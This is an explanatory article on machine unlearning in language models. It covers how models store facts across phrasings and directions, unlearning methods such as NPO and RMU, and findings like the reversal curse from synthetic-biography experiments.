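# What studies of how language models learn facts imply for how broadly unlearning must act

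## What does it mean for a language model to hold a fact, and to have it removed?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives certain information but keeps its other abilities. There are several reasons to want this for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A private person may invoke the right to erasure in European data protection law, a publisher may object that a model reproduces its books, and a developer may want to put instructions for building weapons out of reach. A language model has no single entry to delete for each fact, as a database does, because it spreads what it has learned over billions of numerical weights. Removing a fact therefore requires choosing texts that express it and using them to change the weights. How many texts this takes, and how varied they must be, depends on how models hold facts.

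### Training, and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training runs the model on existing text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over tokens. The loss is close to zero when the right tokens have probabilities close to one, and it grows without limit as those probabilities approach zero. In pretraining, developers train the model on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with their answers.

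We can use the same probabilities to measure whether a model holds a fact. For a question q with right answer a, P(a|q) is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token of a. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about invented authors that much later work builds on, takes the n-th root for an answer of n tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a score of about 0.71.

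The score has limitations. A right answer can lose most of its probability and still be the most likely one, so the model keeps giving it. Or the model can start to answer wrongly while the right answer keeps its probability, which looks like forgetting but isn't. And the score measures only one wording of the answer, usually the one whose probability fine-tuning has inflated. Maini and colleagues therefore also compute a "truth ratio", which compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a reworded right one.

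### Eight routes to one fact

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as the fact that Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry. Because the people are invented, the experimenters know every sentence about them that the model was trained on. If an ordinary model can say where Abraham Lincoln was born, that shows little about how it came by the answer, because its training data may have contained the same question. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) makes this point and also uses invented people.

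The first two wordings in the table are Wu and colleagues' own. The others put the same fact into formats that various researchers test.

| Route | Prompt | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his … | father |
| Reworded statement | The father of Reid Perry is … | Richard Perry |
| Question | Who is Reid Perry's father? | Richard Perry |
| Reverse question | Who is a child of Richard Perry? | Reid Perry |
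| Fill-in-the-blank | Complete the sentence: Reid Perry is the son of ____. | Richard Perry |
| Multiple choice | Who is Reid Perry's father? A. Martin Cole; B. Richard Perry; C. Alan Webb; D. Peter Lunn | B |
| Translation (Spanish) | ¿Quién es el padre de Reid Perry? | Richard Perry |
| Indirect question | What does Reid Perry's father do for a living? | Airline pilot |

A route is one combination of phrasing, format, direction and language in which someone can ask for the fact. Direction means which part of the fact the prompt gives and which part the model must supply.

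These tests are not equally hard. Wu and colleagues score a statement by its last element, so on the first route the model only has to produce the word "father", which is fairly easy to guess when both people are called Perry. The reverse question has four right answers, since Richard Perry has four children in the dataset. In multiple choice, the model answers with a letter that may never have appeared near the fact in training, and blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) includes multiple choice in its benchmark because the model has to use the fact without stating it.

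The indirect question also requires knowing Richard Perry's job, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model lacks that second fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of indirect question, which leaves out the topic's name. For example, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. The indirect version asks about the disaster of January 1986, so the model has to work out which disaster that was.

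Eight is a small sample. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script, and varies the language of the question separately from the language of the answer. That makes more than 30,000 possible pairings, even without any rewording, and the paper scores only a selection of them.

Suppose a model has seen the first statement in training and nothing else about Reid Perry. Completing that statement requires memorization, the ability to reproduce a training text. The other seven routes require extraction, the ability to give a learned fact in answer to a prompt that was absent from training. A model can be capable of memorization without extraction. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a model that correctly completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but cannot answer when asked which city Lincoln was born in. In their 2023 experiments,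 models that had seen each fact in a single phrasing mostly ended up in that state, and Wu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in 2025. Whether a model "holds" a fact therefore depends on which route is tested.

### What counts as removal

Unlearning starts by dividing the training data into a forget set, which contains the examples that carry the unwanted information, and a retain set, which contains everything else. Success is measured against the retrained reference, the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses "exact unlearning" only for retraining itself and "approximate unlearning" for any procedure meant to reach the same result with less compute. Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes far too much compute, so nearly all practical work uses approximate unlearning.

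Why bother with a reference, when one could simply ask for the right answer's probability to be zero? Because zero is what no ignorant model would show. A model that has never met Reid Perry will still find "Perry" a plausible surname for his father. Skow and colleagues build this into their measure, residual access:

(probability after unlearning − probability in the reference) ÷ (probability before unlearning − probability in the reference)

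If the right answer has a probability of 0.90 before unlearning, 0.30 after it and 0.10 in a reference model never trained on the fact, the residual access is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 25 percent. Zero means the unlearned model matches the reference. If the value is negative, the right answer has become less likely than it is in the reference model.

Some researchers would be content with that last outcome. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim to erase as much of the target knowledge as possible. They call this full removal and distinguish it from the classical aim of making the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. Full removal seems the natural goal for hazardous knowledge, but less clearly so for information about a private person, since a model that avoids an answer to an unnatural degree could reveal that there was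 something to hide.

Training a reference model without the facts is practical only in small experiments. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference is a second model fine-tuned without those authors. Nobody can do the equivalent for a model whose facts come from pretraining, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference there. Peleg and colleagues, who remove real facts from pretrained models, test the model's behavior instead. They count a fact as forgotten only if none of their questions about it gets the model to reveal it.

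A complete retain set is just as hard to obtain. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a mixture of texts close in subject to the forget set and general text such as Wikipedia articles. The choice matters because the retain set defines where removal should stop. Removing more than that is over-forgetting, the loss of information that was meant to stay. After removing knowledge of the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues check that the model can still date the shuttle's first flight. They also check how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, a question unrelated to the disaster but with the same form as one of the forget questions.

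The wording of the forget set is also a choice. It can repeat the exact sentences from training, or state the fact in one new phrasing or several. Wu and colleagues try all three. Someone who asks a company to remove a fact can seldom name the training sentences it came from, so in practice the forget set will often reword them.

### Six ways to unlearn

A few methods recur throughout the experiments. In the objectives they minimize, L(F) is the average loss on the forget set and L(R) is the average loss on the retain set.

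Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise L(F), in the hope of undoing what training on the examples in F did. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, because the loss has no upper limit, the method keeps updating the weights at full strength on examples the model has already lost, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject.

GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set and minimizes −L(F) + L(R). In the 2024 TOFU tests it did better than plain gradient ascent, but the model's knowledge of the authors it was meant to retain still fell sharply, along with its knowledge of those it was meant to forget. In 2026, Peleg and colleagues used the same method with much less damage by choosing the training questions more carefully.

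Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to repair gradient ascent. NPO minimizes the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting that the experimenter chooses. Wang and colleagues show that each NPO update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, it is down to a fifth when the answer has dropped to a ninth of its original probability. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

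Refusal training replaces the answers in the forget set with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants, then trains on these question-answer pairs together with the retain set. It lowers the probability of the true answer only by raising that of the refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method, also explicitly penalizes the original answer. Ye and colleagues note that refusal training and DPO need question-answer pairs, whereas gradient ascent and NPO can work on running text.

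Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer, rather than its output. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the method as drawing one random vector u, scaling it by a constant c, and training the model so that forget-set tokens produce activations close to c·u at a chosen layer. The loss is the squared distance ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the activation for a forget-set token, plus a term that keeps retain-set activations close to the original model's.

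*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task-vector subtraction. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the material it should lose, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. If θ is the original weights and θ′ the copy's, the result is θ − α(θ′ − θ). On the language model GPT-2 Large, this cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Toxicity is a general habit, but Wu and colleagues have since applied the same subtraction to single facts, using a copy that they overfit to the forget set.

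### One phrasing in, one phrasing out?

All six methods operate on texts. Their losses are computed from the particular sentences or questions in the forget set, and no term represents the fact that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. Any effect on other routes to that fact occurs because the change generalizes. Maini and colleagues warned in 2024 that an unlearning method might alter a model's output only for queries close to a single one. Newer tests check for this directly. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), for instance, unlearns a claim from one set of examples and then tests the model on another.

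The blunt remedy would be to put every route to the fact into the forget set. Skow and colleagues tried something similar, using forget examples in all the languages at once, and did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages. It is therefore worth knowing whether unlearning one sentence removes much beyond that sentence. It may not, since a model that has learned about Reid Perry's father from one sentence has learned little beyond it.

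## Why can a model recite a fact it cannot answer questions about?

A biography might give a person's name, birth date, birth city and university before naming their employer. If the training data contains only this one biography of the person, a language model can learn to predict the employer from the other details and their order and phrasing, without connecting it to the person. The model will then recite the biography without a mistake but fail to answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", because the question contains her name and none of the surrounding text.

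Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at this explanation in 2023, through an experiment that later studies keep coming back to.

### 100,000 invented biographies

They gave each of 100,000 invented people six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer, and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program drew the first five at random, and the employer determined the sixth. The program then wrote one sentence for each attribute, choosing from about fifty templates per attribute. In the basic version, every person has a single biography, and the attributes always come in the order listed above. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and later sentences use "he", "she" or "they".

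Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights from scratch on these biographies alone, for about 540 passes through the whole set. By the end, the model had memorized the biographies almost completely. Given the text leading up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. A model trained only on biographies needs examples to learn what an answer looks like. The examples and the test covered different people because the model could otherwise have memorized the test answers during fine-tuning. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

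The model averaged 9.7 percent accuracy on the tested half. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which it got right 33 percent of the time. Always guessing New York as the employer's city would score 13.7 percent on that question, so very little of the average is left for the other attributes.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to have destroyed knowledge that was there before. The 9.7 percent result comes from LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small additions to them, leaving little room for overwriting. Fine-tuning all the weights did worse. The model learned nearly every answer about the people in the fine-tuning set but got almost none right about the rest. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better.

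### The same facts, told in more ways

Next, Allen-Zhu and Li changed the biographies but kept the model and the number of training steps the same. A person with five biographies therefore got no extra exposure, since each version appeared about a fifth as often.

| Biographies in pretraining | Questions answered correctly about the tested half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
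| Five rewordings, fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |
| One per person, fixed order, with questions about the other half mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

Shuffling the same sentences into five different orders raised accuracy more than completely rewording them five times in a fixed order. Adding a French translation brought accuracy to about 40 percent, roughly the same as the rewordings did.

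Shuffling each person's sentences only once lowers the result to 4.4 percent because the birth date no longer comes first for most people, and it was the one attribute the model had been partly able to extract. The single shuffle also doesn't bring the benefit of repeated shuffling, which presents the same fact in different ways. With 100,000 people, the training set as a whole contains all 720 possible orders of six sentences, but that variety does little when the model sees each person's facts in only one order.

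The biographies in the last row of the table are as uniform as those in the first, but the model sees questions about half of the people during pretraining instead of afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked how this model learned. It first picked up the answers for the people it had questions about, then memorized those people's biographies, then everyone else's, and only then became able to answer questions about everyone else. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers. The method is effective but needs many questions, which made up four fifths of the training text. Smaller shares gave lower accuracy.

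### Where in the text the answer becomes available

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what the varied biographies had changed inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from a model's internal activations at one point in a text. Those activations depend only on the text up to that point, so if a probe can predict Anya's employer right after her name, the model has connected the employer to the name. If the probe succeeds only five sentences later, the model may need those sentences to make the connection.

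They froze the trained model, except for a small adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into vectors. They then chose six points in each biography, one directly before each attribute, and at each point trained a separate probe to predict each of the six attributes.

With one biography per person, the probes for the employer were right about 2 percent of the time or less, hardly better than guessing, until the point directly before the text named the employer, where their accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly at the first point, before the text had mentioned any of them.

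With five rewordings of each biography that kept the facts in the same order, the probe at the first point got the first token of the field of study right for 42 percent of people, but the first token of the employer for only 5.5 percent. The employer comes near the end of the biography, where the most other information is available to predict it from.

After two sentences, that other information is almost always enough to identify the person without the name. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with anybody else. The model can therefore learn that the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works at Meta Platforms. Allen-Zhu and Li call this flawed logic, but the rule never fails in training, so training doesn't penalize it.

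This also explains the birth dates. In the fixed order, only the name comes before the birth date, so the model must predict the date from the name. The probes read the birth month perfectly at that point. The model still answered only a third of the questions about birth dates correctly, perhaps partly because it had to give the full date without helpful words such as "was born on" before it.

Shuffling works because it makes the surrounding text an unreliable cue. If the employer sometimes comes first and sometimes last, only the name always precedes it. Repeating the full name in every sentence helps for a related reason. Even with one biography per person in a fixed order, it let the probes identify the employer early on for about half of the people.

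But the model can still rely on whatever stays constant. In one variant, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in pairs, always keeping the birth date before the birth city and the employer before the employer's city. The second attribute of each pair was much easier to detect with probes once the first had appeared, even when the wording varied.

Another probe used only the person's full name, without the biography. Its accuracy closely tracked question-answering accuracy across all versions of the training data. This shows that the models already differ before fine-tuning starts, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li warn that fine-tuning is often too late to repair the difference. The correlation does not prove that a link to the name makes questions answerable, since varied training could cause both.

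The same problem appeared in a BERT-type model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides, so reading left to right does not fully explain it. The model did well on birth dates and fields of study but struggled with the other attributes, even when the biographies were varied. Given "WA", such a model can fill in "Bellevue" without knowing who was born there, so it too learns from the neighboring words instead of the name.

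A link from the name is also limited, because it helps a model answer questions that start from the name but not questions that list the attributes and ask who the person is.

### Famous people help the obscure ones

In real training data, thousands of pages describe a head of state and perhaps one describes a local dentist. To imitate this imbalance, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 people kept one biography each, with its sentences shuffled once. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about celebrities.

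Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their own training text had not changed. In a more realistic version, where the language model Llama wrote the biographies, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. Probes showed that the model now connected these people's attributes to their names as well.

Adding more text did not have this effect. When half of the training data came from Wikipedia and books, the model got better at English but still couldn't answer questions about people with only one biography. The celebrity biographies also helped less when they differed in form from the others, for example when their sentences were shuffled while the other biographies kept a fixed order.

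Whether a model can extract a fact therefore depends both on how many ways the fact is worded in its training data and on whether similar facts are worded in many ways there. If this holds for large models, a model can answer questions about someone who appears on a single web page as easily as questions about a celebrity, provided the page resembles the pages about celebrities. Removing information about that person would then require dealing with many more ways of eliciting it than the one wording in the training data.

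### Teaching new facts to a model that has already read the web

The biography models started with no knowledge. Deployed models have been trained on trillions of tokens, including huge numbers of questions with answers, before anyone teaches them a new fact. The celebrity experiment suggests that they should extract facts from a single telling more easily than the biography models did.

Memorizing a text helps a model answer questions about it, but only up to a point. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which the model had mostly not seen. They continued until it gave nearly every token in the articles a probability close to one. This raised the share of questions about these films that the 7-billion-parameter version answered correctly from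 9.5 to 27.6 percent. Further training on questions about other films raised it only to 30.3 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the corresponding figures were 17.2, 41.7 and 46.4 percent.

That is much better than the biography models did, but poor for text the model could recite. With the article in its prompt, the smaller model answered 72.2 percent of the questions. As an example of what goes wrong, Jiang and colleagues cite the article on *Oppenheimer*, where the sentence saying that Jennifer Lame handled the editing does not name the film. Pronouns caused the same problem in the biographies.

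As with the biographies, questions helped most when they came early. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 48.1 percent of the test questions correctly when it was trained first on questions about other films, then on those questions together with their articles, and finally on the test articles. Jiang and colleagues also tried Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Ordinary training on them raised the model's accuracy from 2.9 to 29.6 percent. Accuracy reached 58.1 percent when the model was trained on questions and articles about unrelated topics before the biographies.

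In models newer than Llama-2 (2023), the weakness has shifted from answering questions about a fact to using it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on one repeated sentence in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with common knowledge.

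Even after training on the repeated sentence, the models did well when asked for the fact directly, even in new words. They struggled with questions that required applying it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer in two ways. Strict grading required the right conclusion, in this example that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After training on the repeated sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often recited the fact but failed to apply it. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

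Training on the same sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve answers to the harder questions. But training on 24 different requests to recall or restate the fact, none of which included a worked application, shrank the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. The models could evidently already reason about melting vessels, but repeating one sentence had not taught them the fact in a form they could use in that reasoning.

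Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, come to a similar view from experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote 2,200 short articles about an invented system of categories, with nonsense words such as "gruds" in place of "dogs". The model generally did better with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, to some extent even on plain rewordings of the articles. So they gave a model the training texts in its prompt, had it write rewordings and inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set, which in effect spelled out what the model had failed to learn from the original text, improved results on the rewordings too, and often beat putting the articles in the prompt.

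They also found that cutting documents into single sentences and training on each one separately can help. This fits the biography probes, since sentences that never appear together can't be used to predict one another. But it doesn't always help, since cutting up the articles about gruds without adding rewordings made results worse.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning can still repair a fact after a model has memorized it. Its models first memorized facts by rote, in one variant with a special token instead of natural wording. For each relation, they were then trained on 50 of the memorized facts with a single natural prompt and tested on the other 50 with ten prompts. Several models generalized from the new prompt to facts they had only memorized, and they generalized better when they had memorized the facts better.

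The conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li may be smaller than it seems. When a model learns a fact by rote as a name, a token and an answer, it can predict the answer only from the name, as with the birth dates. The models that learned facts this way had also been through ordinary pretraining. Rote learning of bare pairs never links the answer to the wrong part of the text, which is the problem that fine-tuning cannot easily repair.

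### How many wordings, and which kind?

In the biography experiment, five wordings were enough. But Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that rewording had no lasting advantage over exact repetition. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, and inserted invented passages into the ordinary training text ten times, 100 steps apart. After each exposure, the probability of the right answer rose sharply and then slowly fell. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for reworded sentences, and least for statements that combined information from several sentences.

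When each exposure used a new paraphrase, the difference between copied and reworded sentences almost disappeared. But exact repetition produced larger jumps on all three tests, including the one that used reworded sentences. The model also forgot repeated passages faster, and after 2,000 steps both kinds of training gave about the same results.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, think batch size explains the disagreement. A batch is the set of texts that a model processes before each change to its weights. They trained OLMo-2 models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the models' earlier training data. In small batches, repeating the original document helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Nine paraphrases delayed this drop and kept the larger models improving for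 about 40 exposures. In larger batches, which mixed each document with unrelated text, performance did not collapse, so paraphrases helped less. At a batch size of 256, most of their advantage was gone, and for some models repeating the original worked better.

The two older studies used very different batch sizes, about 49,000 tokens for Allen-Zhu and Li and about 4.2 million for Chang and colleagues. That makes batch size a plausible explanation, but the studies also differ in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model only on biographies, repeated hundreds of times, and tested whether it could answer questions, while Chang and colleagues trained OLMo on each passage ten times among ordinary text and tested only whether it could complete sentences.

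Lee and colleagues also tested a more thorough kind of variety by having a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The same content then appeared with different explanations and in different contexts. The table shows the results after they resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model for 100 steps, with large batches and equal amounts of text about each document.

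| Training text | Multiple choice: stated facts | Multiple choice: inferences | Log-probability of sentence endings close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| Original document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| Original, paraphrases and reworked versions | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| Reworked versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

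Paraphrases added almost nothing, but the reworked versions clearly helped, even though they contained the tested phrases less often than the original did. The model in the last row, which never saw the original document, was the worst of the trained models at completing the document's sentences but the best at answering questions about it. The gains are modest in absolute terms. In a separate comparison of model sizes, they hardly appeared at 1 billion weights and grew from 7 billion upwards.

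No fixed number of wordings makes a fact extractable. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites the finding that five suffice, but uses 200 to 300 short texts about each invented entity in each language, because facts on the real web appear in that many forms. Facts that models can use well have probably reached them in many forms too, so an unlearning forget set made of light paraphrases would cover only a narrow part of that range.

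### When the answers stop but the fact remains

The models described so far could not answer questions about a fact because they had learned it in too few forms. Models can also lose the ability to answer later. O'Neill and colleagues taught the smaller Qwen3 model twenty facts one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1 percent of the questions correctly when every fact was taught as a repeated sentence, and 46 percent when every fact was taught through varied examples.

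Surprisingly, facts learned from varied examples were no sturdier than facts learned by repetition. In a follow-up experiment, the model learned one fact from either a repeated sentence or varied examples, then learned ten more in one of the same two ways. When the later facts came as repeated sentences, the model kept 9.0 percent accuracy on a first fact learned by repetition and 7.8 percent on one learned from varied examples. When the later facts came in varied examples, it kept 47.8 and 44.2 percent, respectively. Only the form of the later training made a clear difference. Part of the reason may be that training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples.

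O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts from the repeated-sentence runs on which the model now failed every question. They measured the log probability of a plain statement of each fact before the model learned it, right after, and at the end of the run. Typically, 69 percent of the original increase remained. In about two thirds of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it learned later. They measured only one statement per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers. Still, these facts would have appeared lost on a test with only questions.

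## Why does a fact learned in one direction or format not carry over to another?

After training on reworded and shuffled biographies, a model could answer nearly every question that gave a person's name and asked for an attribute. In *Knowledge Manipulation*, a companion paper from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li instead gave models all six attributes of a person and asked only for the first name. The models got almost none right.

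The varied wording didn't help here because every biography still began with the name. Allen-Zhu and Li tried larger models and up to fifty times as many people. They also added reverse questions and answers about half of the people to the training text, but accuracy on the other half stayed near zero. Even repeating the full name in every shuffled sentence made no difference, although this put the name after many of the attributes. Presumably the model could copy the name from the first sentence and never had to work it out from the attributes. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before first mentioning the name, so that a question giving those attributes followed the order of the text.

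### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure at almost the same time and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" does not learn to produce A when given B.

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, paired each with a description that fits only that person, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on sentences stating these facts. For 30 of the celebrities, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, every sentence put the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. The researchers then tested the models with prompts that were not in the training data.

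| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. The 50 percent figure is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

Training could make the right name more likely without making it likely enough for the model to produce it. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference across four model sizes, with three training runs for each. In eleven of the twelve runs, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. Other training settings, a different model family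 and a dataset more than ten times larger did not help either.

The order of the question and answer in training instructions had a similar effect. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with that answer" later answered the question correctly more than 80 percent of the time. When the instructions put the answer first, accuracy was below 7 percent.

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they asked about the 1,573 parents it had correctly named, it could name the celebrity child in only 33 percent of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the invented celebrities provide, because nobody outside OpenAI knows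 how often GPT-4's training data stated each fact in each order. GPT-4's training may also have made it avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

The models can reverse a statement when it is in their prompt. They fail only when they have to retrieve it from their weights.

### Knowing the date but not the year

Order also matters within a single answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies use American-style dates, such as "October 2, 1996". Some models could state a person's full birth date but often failed when asked for the year alone. In training, the year had always followed the month and day, and the models apparently had to write those out before they could give the year.

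The same thing happened with pairs of attributes. In some versions of the biographies, the employer always came before the employer's city. Models trained on these did almost perfectly when asked for the company and then the city, but much worse when asked for the city first. Shuffling the sentences in training removed the difference.

A model that can state a fact on request may still be unable to use it in a simple judgment. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that knew nearly everyone's birth date and trained it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After examples about 10,000 people, it was right about others 75.9 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent, even though there are only twelve months to learn. A model trained to write down the month before answering reached 94.2 percent. Comparing two people's fields of study on an invented ranking was even harder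 without writing the fields down first. After examples about 50,000 people, accuracy was 53.9 percent without this step and 99.6 percent with it.

### When multiple choice succeeds and free recall fails

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then tested them with open-ended questions and with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Open-ended answers are scored by the share of the right answer's words that appear in the response.

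| Order in training | The question gives | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |

The reversal curse disappeared in multiple choice for facts stated with the name first. The model could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. For facts stated with the description first, the model could produce the right name on its own but did little better than guessing when it had to pick the name from a list.

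To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked several of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models nearly always wrote a sentence that began with a name, even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only among the options. This works if training put names first, because the model can go through the names in the list and recall what it knows about each person in the order it learned it. If training put descriptions first, starting from a name doesn't help the model recall the fact. For example, one model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton.

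Lin and colleagues conclude that models understand that A and B are equivalent and are just bad at recalling A from B. Their explanation makes this doubtful, since a model that checks each option in the forward direction needs no link from B to A. The results do show that a model can pass a free-answer test and fail a multiple-choice test on the same fact, or the reverse, so neither format alone establishes whether the model has learned the fact.

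### Why next-token training strengthens only one direction

When a model trains on "A is B", it learns to predict B from A. This training doesn't reward predicting A from B, because A comes first. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but need not add information about A to its representation of B.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out for very small models. The simplest one reads a single token and predicts the next. For every pair of tokens x and y it has one weight, Θ(x,y), the score it gives to y after x. The probability of B after A is

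p(B|A) = exp Θ(A,B) ÷ Σₖ exp Θ(A,k)

where the sum runs over all tokens k in the vocabulary. The loss on the training text "A B" is then

−log p(B|A) = −Θ(A,B) + log Σₖ exp Θ(A,k)

Every weight in this expression has A in the first position. Θ(B,A), the weight that a reverse question depends on, does not occur in it. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the slopes are

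- for Θ(A,B): −(1 − p(B|A)), so this weight rises;
- for Θ(A,k), where k is any other token: p(k|A), so these weights fall;
- for Θ(B,A): zero.

Suppose there are four tokens and all weights start at zero, so that every probability is 0.25. One training step of size 1 on A followed by B raises p(B|A) to 0.48 and leaves p(A|B) at 0.25. With more steps, p(B|A) approaches 1 and p(A|B) still doesn't change. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove this for any vocabulary size in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. The result matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that, in the reverse direction, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

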